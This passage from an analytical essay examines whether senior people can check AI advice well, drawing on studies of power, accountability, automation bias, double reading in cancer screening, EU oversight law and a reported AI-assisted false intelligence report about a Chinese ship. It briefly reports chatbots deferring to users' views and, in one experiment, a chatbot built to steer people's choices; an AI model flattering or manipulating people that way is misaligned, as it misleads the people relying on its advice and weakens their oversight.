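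The murder mystery shows the mechanism best. Everyone received the same 45 clues, but each of eight further clues went to only one person, and a team was unlikely to identify the murderer without combining those eight. The leader held two of them and the other two members held three each, so six of the eight had to come from someone other than the leader.

| Team task | Leader's share of the talking (after writing about power / not) | Team's result (after writing about power / not) |
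|---|---|---|
| Everest expedition | 33% / 19% | 59% / 76% of goals reached |
| Murder mystery, with a named leader | 42% / 33% | 3 of 12 / 9 of 12 teams correct |
| Choosing a finance chief, no reminder | 35% / 24% | 0 of 9 / 5 of 9 teams correct |

In the mystery task, teams whose leader felt powerful also learned fewer of the eight clues, an average of 4.2 compared with 5.4 for the other teams. As far as we can tell from the experiment, the missing clues never came up, and members didn't deliberately withhold them.

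The effect depended on holding the title of leader as well as on feeling powerful. In half of the mystery teams, the person who did the writing task had no badge saying "LEADER". Team members still rated those who had written about power as slightly more domineering, but didn't let them talk much more than those who had done the other task. More than half of these teams found the murderer, whether or not that person had written about power. Tost and colleagues conclude that a domineering manner does damage when other people defer to it, and that they do so when the person holds an official position.

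These differences are surprisingly large for a few sentences of writing, and there are reasons to distrust their size. Each comparison in the last two experiments rests on about ten teams per condition. In the Everest experiment, leaders in the power group also had to write about how their experience of power could inform their strategy for the next day. That is close to telling them to act powerfully, so the result may partly be a demand effect. Nobody timed the Everest discussions. Team members estimated the shares of talking afterwards, when they already knew how their expedition had gone, and a team that had failed may have overestimated how much its leader talked.

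As a simple remedy, the third experiment had some leaders read beforehand that every member had "something unique to contribute" and that hearing everyone's views could be critical to a good decision. Among those leaders, the ones who had written about power talked hardly more than the others (28% against 26%), and their teams chose the best candidate about as often. But the test of whether the reminder changed the effect of power on performance was inconclusive (p = .08), so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the reminder.

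An approver may never hold a discussion of this kind. If she reads a finished recommendation alone and signs it, she can't talk over anyone, but nobody can offer her the missing clue either, so her decision depends on what the document contains.

### Doubts that drop out on the way up

Hill's theory of "qualification attrition" describes how advice loses its caveats as it passes up to the person in charge. For example, an analyst might conclude with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and one supplier remains available. By the time this reaches an executive, it may read "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". This can happen without anyone being careless, lying or fearing the boss.

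Caveats can get lost on the way to an executive even when everyone involved is careful. Suppose a caveat has to survive an AI summary, a manager's briefing and the executive's own reading, with a 90% chance at each step. The chance that she still has it in mind when she signs is about 73%. If the analysis had five such caveats, each kept or lost independently, the chance that she has all five in mind would be only about 21%. Real caveats probably disappear together, when someone cuts the paragraph that contains them, which makes the executive more likely to receive either all of them or none.

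Hill is concerned about summaries that keep the conclusion but lose the caveats. They create what he calls a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds the approver can see, understand and question. He doesn't object to summaries as such, since one page can keep every condition that matters, while a hundred pages can bury the decisive one in an appendix.

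If every recommendation reaches an approver in the same confident tone, the tone can't help her tell shaky ones from solid ones. Her ability to distinguish them (d′) would fall even though her judgement is as good as ever. No experiment on power has measured this effect.

Hill acknowledges that nobody has tested the theory. He predicts that missing caveats will make bad commitments more likely, even when the analysis was sound and everybody along the way relied on it sensibly. Researchers could test this by giving executives the same analysis with or without its caveats. They could also follow real recommendations through successive drafts and record what disappears at each stage. To see how much has been lost by the end, they could ask the approver what the recommendation rests on and compare her answer with the analyst's first draft.

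Hill also proposes comparing chains that include an AI with ordinary ones, because people were dropping caveats from briefings long before AI. He suspects AI makes the problem worse by producing more intermediate versions, faster, each of which looks complete. That is plausible, but an AI summary could also keep conditions that a hurried manager would have cut, so the comparison might favour either kind of chain.

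Inviting questions can prompt subordinates to report a mistake they have noticed, as when a student sees a surgeon's error, but it can't recover a caveat they never read. If the people in an executive's meeting have read only the version that calls option A optimal, they can't tell her the caveat about the supplier, and she would have to go back to the analyst for it.

### The report about a Chinese ship

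In September 2026, CNN covered a case in which officials did go back to check, but very late. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

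*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the format of a standard intelligence report, which apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

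Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources also described military planes in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account that, just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, found that AI had helped to generate it, and discovered the mistake about the cargo. The military called off the boarding. One source described the report as "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war.

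The case only partly fits Hill's theory, which concerns chains in which every step is competent, because here the first step was wrong. But the officials seem to have learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo only when they looked into the report, so the conclusion had apparently reached them without its source. Hill expects a claim's source to be one of the qualifications that get lost. An officer who knew that the identification rested on a chatbot's reading of a manifest would have had an obvious reason to check it before sending planes.

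Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain the uncertainty behind their data in their briefings. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of where the data came from.

Missing details limit what this case can show. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government, and that CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. The published accounts don't give the analyst's questions or the chatbot's exact answer, so we can't tell whether the analyst dropped a caveat. The chatbot may have said the cargo might be nuclear components and the analyst reported it as fact,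 or the chatbot may have been certain itself.

The accounts also don't explain why officials looked again. Perhaps a junior officer voiced a doubt, which would show that subordinates can stop an operation even at that stage. Perhaps a senior commander, about to authorise armed Americans to board a Chinese ship, asked what the claim rested on, which would be strong evidence for senior approval. Or a routine review before boarding may have caught the problem, regardless of anyone's rank or courage. Until the reason is known, both supporters and critics of senior approvers can cite the case.

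An official inquiry might clarify what happened. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and the strike on the school in Minab. The material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. The account of the ship still relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

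### An adviser with no career to protect

An AI adviser might seem to solve the problem of subordinates staying silent, because it doesn't need a promotion and a surgeon's anger won't affect its next job. The model that reviewed Anthropic's draft risk report made criticisms that a junior employee might have hesitated to make.

But fear is only one reason bosses hear too little disagreement. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, so an executive who reveals her preference may get deference even from an AI that doesn't fear her. An AI also has only the information people give it. In the murder mystery, an AI given only the 45 shared clues could still have argued for the wrong suspect. And if a summary leaves out an AI's objection, the AI can't go to the executive and repeat it, as a worried analyst can.

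An AI could also make subordinates less likely to speak up. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that machine outputs can acquire authority when organisations delegate tasks to machines and write rules around them. If so, a subordinate who disagrees with a recommendation the boss has accepted is challenging the machine's authority as well as the boss's.

Something similar happened in January 1982, when Air Florida Flight 90 began its takeoff from Washington in heavy snow. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the gauges showed far more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer, who was flying, said that something wasn't right. The captain disagreed. The first officer said he still didn't think it was right, and then, on the cockpit recording, "maybe it is". The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, and 78 people died. Both the captain and the instruments had contradicted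 the first officer. One accident can't show how often this happens, and this one doesn't fit the pattern of captains at the controls, but it shows how quickly a subordinate can back away from a correct doubt.

Deferring may even be reasonable, given what a junior knows. Suppose an analyst is judging whether a building is a weapons store, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. She is right 80% of the time, while her commander and the AI are each right 90% of the time. If she disagrees with the commander and no one has consulted the AI, she has a 31% chance of being right. If the commander and the AI have independently reached the opposite answer to hers, her chance falls to about 5%.

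But if the commander just adopted the AI's answer, she is disagreeing with only one opinion, and her chance of being right is still 31%. When a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless objection, she should speak up whenever that chance is above about 9%. She should therefore speak up only if the commander didn't check the answer himself, but she usually can't tell whether he did. An analyst who assumes her commander checked will stay silent even when he didn't.

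An AI that disagrees with the boss should have the opposite effect. A student who would never tell a surgeon that he is making a mistake may be willing to point out that the screen has flagged one. She is only reporting what the machine shows, and if it is wrong, she won't be the one embarrassed. So whether AI makes subordinates more or less likely to speak up may depend on how often it agrees with the person in charge. Agreement is probably more common when an executive has consulted a chatbot about her plan before the meeting.

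Neither Salazar's students nor Tost's teams worked with an AI, so this remains a guess. An extension of the surgical experiment could test it. The surgeon would make the same mistake in front of every student, while a screen showed AI advice supporting his decision to some students, advice against it to others, and nothing to the rest. Other students would see him make a correct decision under the same three conditions, so that researchers could separate useful objections from needless ones. If fewer students caught the mistake when the advice supported it than when the screen was blank, a hospital that had bought the system as an extra check would have weakened the check its students already provided.

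## Authority and accountability of the approver

The best reason to have senior people check AI advice is that a checker without authority can't stop anyone from acting on it. A surgeon can ignore a student who points out his mistake. Similarly, an analyst may notice that a building on an AI's target list is a school, but if her commander can put it back on the list, she can only advise against striking it.

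People without authority may also stop looking for errors. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI makes a decision. The person must make an effort to learn which choice is better, and the organisation is more likely to let the person decide when it wants that effort.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a checker always finds the error when she checks an output. Stopping an error is worth 100 to her, and the effort of checking an output counts as 5 against it. The average benefit of checking is 10, which is more than the effort, so she checks. If her superiors overrule four out of five of her refusals, the benefit drops to 2, and she will approve outputs without checking them. Her d′ then falls to 0, although she is as skilled as before.

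The model also implies that an organisation may invest less in making its AI reliable so that people keep making an effort.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats authority as one of several things an overseer needs. *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. *Article 14* requires the system's maker to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

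Neither article mentions rank. A chief executive who has never learned to interpret a system's output has authority but lacks competence, so she doesn't meet the standard. But according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that have to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The chart can identify who is allowed to refuse an output, but it can't show whether that person would know when to do so.

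The requirement about automation bias is modest, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. General warnings had only weak and mixed effects in the review by Blanchard and colleagues.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two people like Checker A, working independently, would stop 84% of wrong matches instead of 60%, but also 19% of right ones instead of 10%. There is a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule need not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in those fields can do great harm.

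None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a separate duty concerning staff in general. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

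European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer decides. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, therefore require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender's formal freedom to disagree with the score may therefore not be enough to avoid the rule.

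The AI Act does not cover purely military systems. The US Department of Defense has its own directive on autonomous weapons, which it revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every attack. Instead, senior officials review many of these weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. They approve a system rather than its individual outputs, and they have time to consult experts. A commander who orders a strike from an AI-ranked list makes a different kind of decision, which these reviews were not designed for.

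### Inspectors who could ignore the list

Having authority to override an AI does not ensure that people use it well. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) studied restaurant inspectors in a large American city who could choose which restaurants to visit. The team's preliminary draft of the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

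In early 2016, the city asked each inspector to rank the restaurants they planned to visit. Its data team then added restaurants that two algorithms rated as likely to break health rules, shuffled the list and asked the inspectors to work through it from the top. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, while the other also used information from the review site Yelp. The inspectors knew that the data team had added restaurants, but nobody told them that the team had used algorithms to choose which ones.

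The inspectors gave one point for a minor fault, two for a more serious one and five for a risk such as poor refrigeration.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inspector | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Only the simple algorithm | 97 | 29% | almost 12 |
| Only the Yelp algorithm | 108 | 27% | almost 12 |

The inspectors were about half as likely to visit restaurants the algorithms chose as restaurants they chose themselves, although the algorithms' choices had many more violations. If the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited, the inspectors could have found about 40% more violations in the same number of visits by going to the algorithms' choices first. That is a big assumption, because nobody knows how many violations the skipped restaurants had.

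Inspectors might have had good reasons to depart from the list. Their most common explanation was that the algorithms ignored distance, but a restaurant the algorithms had chosen was often closer than the one they visited next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors prioritized more overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants. Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other aims, but without substantially improving on them.

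Inspectors may have based some of their choices on rules of thumb. People involved in the project said that inspectors associated violations with seafood restaurants, chains and older businesses. The restaurants the inspectors favoured had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the two algorithms chose.

These inspectors were not senior officials, and no group in the study was required to follow the list. The study's closest evidence on seniority comes from another city's department, which reported whether its inspectors ever used algorithmic recommendations. Of those with three to twelve years' service, 13 of 16 did, compared with 4 of 7 newer inspectors and 5 of 10 with longer service. These groups are far too small to show that long service makes inspectors dismissive of the recommendations.

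Judges have much more authority than inspectors, and most of them also override algorithms badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these decisions were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

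All these judges could override the algorithm, but only about one in ten did so well enough to improve on it. An organisation that chose its approver by authority alone would probably pick someone whose overrides would not improve on it. To choose better, it would need a record of how each candidate's past overrides turned out, which few organisations have for their most senior people.

### The safety of agreeing with the machine

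People can have the right to refuse advice and still be afraid to do so. Kentucky provides unusually clear evidence because the algorithm its judges used began making recommendations while its predictions stayed the same. At first, judges saw only an estimate of how risky a defendant was. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains that from June 2011 they also saw a recommendation when the risk score was below a certain level. Albright, who studied the change, found that recommendations for lenient bail made judges set lenient bail 50% more often.

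The recommendation told the judges nothing new about the defendants. Albright argues that it instead gave them "cover". A judge who releases somebody who then commits a crime can expect less blame if the official recommendation was lenient.

Cover can move an approver's threshold a long way. Suppose she expects 2 units of blame for approving an AI recommendation that turns out wrong, and 10 for rejecting one that turns out right. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, rejecting it reduces her expected blame only when

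2 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

so she should reject only if p is above 83%. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the organisation wants her to reject whenever p is above 9%. Between those figures, she protects herself by approving recommendations that the organisation needs her to stop.

This strengthens the case for senior approvers if they have less to fear from blame. But a judge is the most senior person in a courtroom, and nobody there can punish her for being strict or lenient. If Albright is right, judges still wanted protection, presumably against blame from outside the courtroom. A chief executive facing press criticism or a shareholder lawsuit could want it just as much, and following the system's recommendation may be easier to defend than overriding it.

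### Kinds of accountability

Protection from blame matters to approvers because they expect to answer for their decisions. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who may judge it. They have found that its effects depend on what people must justify, to whom, and when they learn that they will have to.

A commander has outcome accountability if his superiors ask whether the strike hit the right target, and procedural accountability if they ask how he checked. He may know before reading the AI's list of targets that he will have to explain his decision, or find out only after ordering the strike. He may or may not know what his superiors want to hear.

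Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy, cares about how they decided and has not revealed its own views. Other kinds of accountability can make judgement worse. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, people who knew the audience's views tended to move toward them, while people who had already committed themselves to a position spent their effort defending it.

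Judging approvers by outcomes is also unreliable because errors are rare. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, an executive who approves 50 recommendations without reading them has a 36% chance of letting no errors through. A careful executive who catches 60% of the errors has a 67% chance. A clean record is less than twice as likely from the careful executive, so it is only weak evidence of care.

Asking about the procedure avoids this problem but does not necessarily improve judgement. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify how they had reached some of their judgements. Participants were less confident about those judgements but no more accurate, and they seemed to reach them in the same way. Lower confidence could still help if it makes an overconfident approver ask for verification.

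### Accountability and automation errors

Accountability can make people less likely to follow a machine blindly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students showed automation bias if they missed a problem because the aid had not flagged it (an error of omission) or followed the aid against better evidence on their instruments (an error of commission). Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not reduce it, so an executive who has to explain only why an approval took so long may not check the advice any better.

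A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating.

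Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also stress whether people felt accountable.

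Feeling accountable may not have caused the pilots' better performance, since conscientious people probably both feel more accountable and check more. But the experiment suggests that telling an experienced professional she will have to explain her decisions may change little. Pilots already know that a mistake could kill them and their passengers. A chief physician who has answered for patients for twenty years may likewise treat signing another form as routine.

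A fall in errors of commission also can't show by itself whether accountability improves discrimination or just makes people more suspicious of the aid.

### Choosing advice that looks objective

People who expect to justify a decision may prefer whichever adviser is easiest to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Participants then saw an estimate from either an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, while others were reporting its value in a business loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues expected the loan applicants to feel more accountable because a lender would examine their figure.

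When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. Aghazadeh and colleagues suspected that people see algorithms as objective and want to appear objective themselves. In a further experiment on the loan application, they gave some people the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. Those who aimed for objectivity preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than those who aimed for accuracy.

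Some participants also learned that their adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. Among people deciding whether to sell, this increased reliance on both the human adviser and the algorithm. Among the loan applicants, it increased reliance on the human adviser but had a much smaller effect for the algorithm, perhaps because accountable people paid more attention to the algorithm's fallibility.

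Accountability pushed people toward the algorithm in one situation and made them more wary of it in another. Neither result shows whether they became better at spotting bad estimates. Accountability was also not the only thing that varied, since applying for a loan and selling a house give people different reasons to want a high or low figure.

The preference for advice that looks objective may matter more as an approver becomes more senior. A chief executive has to defend her decisions to a board, regulators and the public, who cannot examine most of the details. She could favor an AI assessment full of numbers mainly because it will impress them.

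### Feeling responsible

A person can be accountable for a decision without feeling responsible for it, and a persuasive AI may make this more likely. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed only some of them the reasons for its recommendations. Seeing the reasons made the AI seem more transparent. This perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible, which were both associated with more such cases.

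Matschak and colleagues varied the explanations, not the feeling of responsibility, so they can't show that this feeling caused the errors. The participants also had little at stake in each decision. Even so, an executive whose signature makes her legally responsible might examine a well-argued AI assessment less carefully because she feels the AI has already made the decision.

Responsibility also seems to affect how powerful people treat human advisers. See and colleagues found that people who feel powerful take less advice, but De Wit and colleagues compared powerful people who see power mainly as an opportunity to do what they want with those who see it mainly as a responsibility for what they must take care of. In the first of three studies, supervisors described how they saw their power, and their subordinates rated how readily the supervisors took advice. In the second, managers and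 other professionals thought about their power in one of these two ways before receiving advice from experts. In the third, participants took on a powerful role, described to them as either a responsibility or an opportunity, and received advice from a less powerful teammate.

In all three studies, people who saw their power as a responsibility took more advice. De Wit and colleagues had expected them to be less confident, but found instead that they valued advice more. If so, an organisation can make a leader more receptive to advice without first undermining her confidence. De Wit and colleagues also expect changing how leaders see their power to be easier than making them less overconfident.

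Feeling responsible could make an approver better or worse at checking AI advice. A commander who feels responsible might listen to the lawyer who objects to one building on the list. He might also value the AI's advice more, even when it is wrong, though De Wit and colleagues studied only advice from people.

### Who can question the most senior person?

When the most senior person in the room approves a decision, she often does not have to justify it to anyone there. She may have to answer to a board, a court, a minister or the public, but usually later, and mainly if something goes wrong. By then she has committed herself to the decision and has a strong reason to defend it. Her audience also tends to know less about it than she does.

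The approver may also know what her audience wants. A chief executive whose board is eager to launch a product can guess that it will welcome a favourable risk assessment. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive needs advance approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only in exceptional cases.

Expecting to answer for a decision later may not be enough to make an approver check AI advice carefully. Krafton's chief executive knew he might have to justify himself to a judge, because a subordinate had warned him of a lawsuit, but the company still followed most of ChatGPT's plan.

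A junior approver, by contrast, is accountable when she decides, because her boss can question her immediately. But she probably knows what he wants to hear, and Tetlock's research suggests that she will move toward his view.

The senior person escapes that pressure only because no superior is present, and for the same reason nobody asks how she checked the advice. She could explain her reasoning to the staff before signing, but if they depend on her for promotion, few will press her when her explanation is poor.

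## Ways of arranging approval when the approver is senior

An organisation that keeps a senior approver can have someone else report first, or change what she sees, when she sees it and how many approvals she gives. No experiment appears to have tried such an arrangement on powerful and less powerful approvers and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from other people doing similar work:

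| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | People in the closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A separate checker reports first and can halt the action | Subordinates stay silent or lack authority | Medical students assisting a surgeon |
| Two independent reviews | Any one person misses errors | Radiologists with 1 to 20 years' experience |
| The approver judges before seeing the AI's answer | She never forms a view of her own | Junior and senior doctors, members of the public |
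| Planted errors | Nobody knows how well she checks | Airport security screeners |
| Sources and doubts travel with the recommendation | Caveats drop out on the way up | Members of the public, clinicians |
| A cap on approvals per hour | She has too little time | Novices searching X-ray images |

Some studies of double reading and of judging first recorded the doctors' experience, but none measured their power. For the other arrangements, any conclusion about senior approvers is an extrapolation.

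### A checker who reports first

If an AI proposes drug doses and a chief physician approves them, the hospital could have a pharmacist check each proposal first, write down any objection before the chief gives her opinion, and hold back any dose he considers wrong. Reporting first keeps him from being influenced by her view, and the right to hold back a dose gives him a reason to look for errors. The chief then reviews someone else's work instead of defending her own, like a captain who monitors while the first officer flies.

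*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a programme in which an AI can require people to discuss a woman's case but can't recall her for more tests. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either suspects cancer, the case goes to a meeting of two readers and a programme director. The case also goes to the meeting if the AI gives it the highest risk score, even if both radiologists saw nothing wrong. A false alarm from the AI takes up only some of their time.

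The hospital must also decide who can release a dose that the pharmacist has held back. If the chief can release it alone, the pharmacist is only advising her, but if nobody can, one mistaken pharmacist can keep a patient from a necessary drug. A second pharmacist from outside the chief's department could decide, within a time limit that depends on how urgently the patient needs the drug.

This arrangement requires the hospital to pay somebody expert enough to disagree with a chief physician, and that person may delay some correct doses. The evidence for it is indirect. In the surgical simulation by Salazar and colleagues, an encouraging surgeon made students much more willing to object, but the students had no power to stop the operation.

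### Two reviews and a rule for disagreement

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of an AI's wrong outputs. If they work independently and either can stop an output, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they catch 84%.

Now suppose the first reviewer is the senior approver, and the second sees her approval and defers to it 70% of the time. Of every 40 wrong outputs she missed, he judges only 12 for himself and catches about 7. Together they catch about 67%:

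share caught = c + (1 − c) × (1 − d) × c

Here c is the share of errors each reviewer catches alone (0.6), and d is how often the second reviewer defers (0.7). At these values, the organisation pays two reviewers but catches few more errors than it would with one.

The result also depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. The table assumes that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and that each reviewer, like Checker A, rejects 10% of the correct ones.

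| Arrangement | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Errors left, counted equally | Cost if a missed error counts as ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 | 90 | 130 | 490 |
| Two, the second defers 70% of the time | about 67 | about 114 | about 147 | about 442 |
| Two independent, either can reject | 84 | 171 | 187 | 331 |
| Two independent, both must reject | 36 | 9 | 73 | 649 |
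| Two independent, a third settles disagreements | about 65 | about 25 | about 60 | about 377 |

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the best rule is to let either reviewer reject. The EU's two-person rule for remote identification also lets either reviewer reject. Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements catches only slightly more errors than using one reviewer, but rejects far fewer correct outputs.

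Real reviewers also tend to miss the same things. If the briefing hides 20 of the 100 errors from everyone, and each reviewer still catches 60, two independent reviewers together catch 75 instead of 84. Using a second AI as the other reviewer may not help because different systems can reuse the same data, as Hill points out.

Mammography offers the most evidence, because two readers examine every image in much of Europe. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. Among the women whom first readers recalled for further tests, 616 cancers were found. Second readers, who could not see the first opinion, recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading found 13% more cancers but also sent 530 women without cancer for further tests.

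In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed 1.1 million screenings in England to find out whether second readers defer to first readers. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader recalled her too in 74.7% of cases if they could see the first opinion and 69.8% if they could not. But when the first reader had seen nothing wrong, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way.

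An approval is more like an all-clear than an alarm, so these figures give no sign of the deference that would reduce 84% to 67%. But the first reader was not necessarily the second reader's superior, so the figures don't rule out such deference when the approver is senior. The comparison is also imperfect, because first readers recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader could not see their opinion, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

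Differences in experience seem to matter. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in a Scottish screening service agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less (r = −.395). Skill alone would not easily explain this, because experienced second readers should make fewer mistakes and so agree more often. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it had only 11 readers and did not count cancers that appeared between screenings. If an organisation can't hide the first opinion, it would be sensible to have the less senior person review first.

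Telling approvers when an opinion comes from an AI may also help. In an experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings by other radiologists or an AI. They found the cancer in only 20 of 52 cases where the first reading had missed it, though some of those cancers were probably hard for anyone to see. When first opinions were equally wrong, the odds that the radiologists would overturn an opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI as from another radiologist. When they were told that the first reader was an AI, the share of readings in which they corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%.

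The people who settle disagreements can also discard what a second reviewer adds. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of about 45,600 women from two London centres to test replacing the second reader with an AI. Pairs of readers settled the disputed cases. Using AI as the second reader did no worse than using two human readers and halved the number of ordinary readings. But disputed cases rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that reviewed only disagreements.

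The pairs also overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. In 80 of these, doctors found the cancer only later, between screenings or at the next one. The pairs sometimes had reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that researchers could check. Even so, an organisation that asks its most senior person to settle disputes with an AI should find out how often that person's decisions are right.

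### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Experience only partly protects an approver from being misled by a wrong AI answer that she sees before making her own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

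The obvious remedy is to have the approver write down a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people tended to prefer the designs they performed worse with, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from cognitive forcing. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people also over-relied on the AI less when they answered first.

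Other attempts to make people stop and think have failed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without help, they followed it in 71.7% of decisions. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but the same warning had no detectable effect when people also had to write a response. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Participants also wrote their responses after seeing the advice, rather than making their own judgment first. The paper also cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

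*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial, in which 70 American doctors diagnosed cases based on real patients. Some saw an AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own answers and then consulted it. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second. Adjusting for years of experience did not change the main result.

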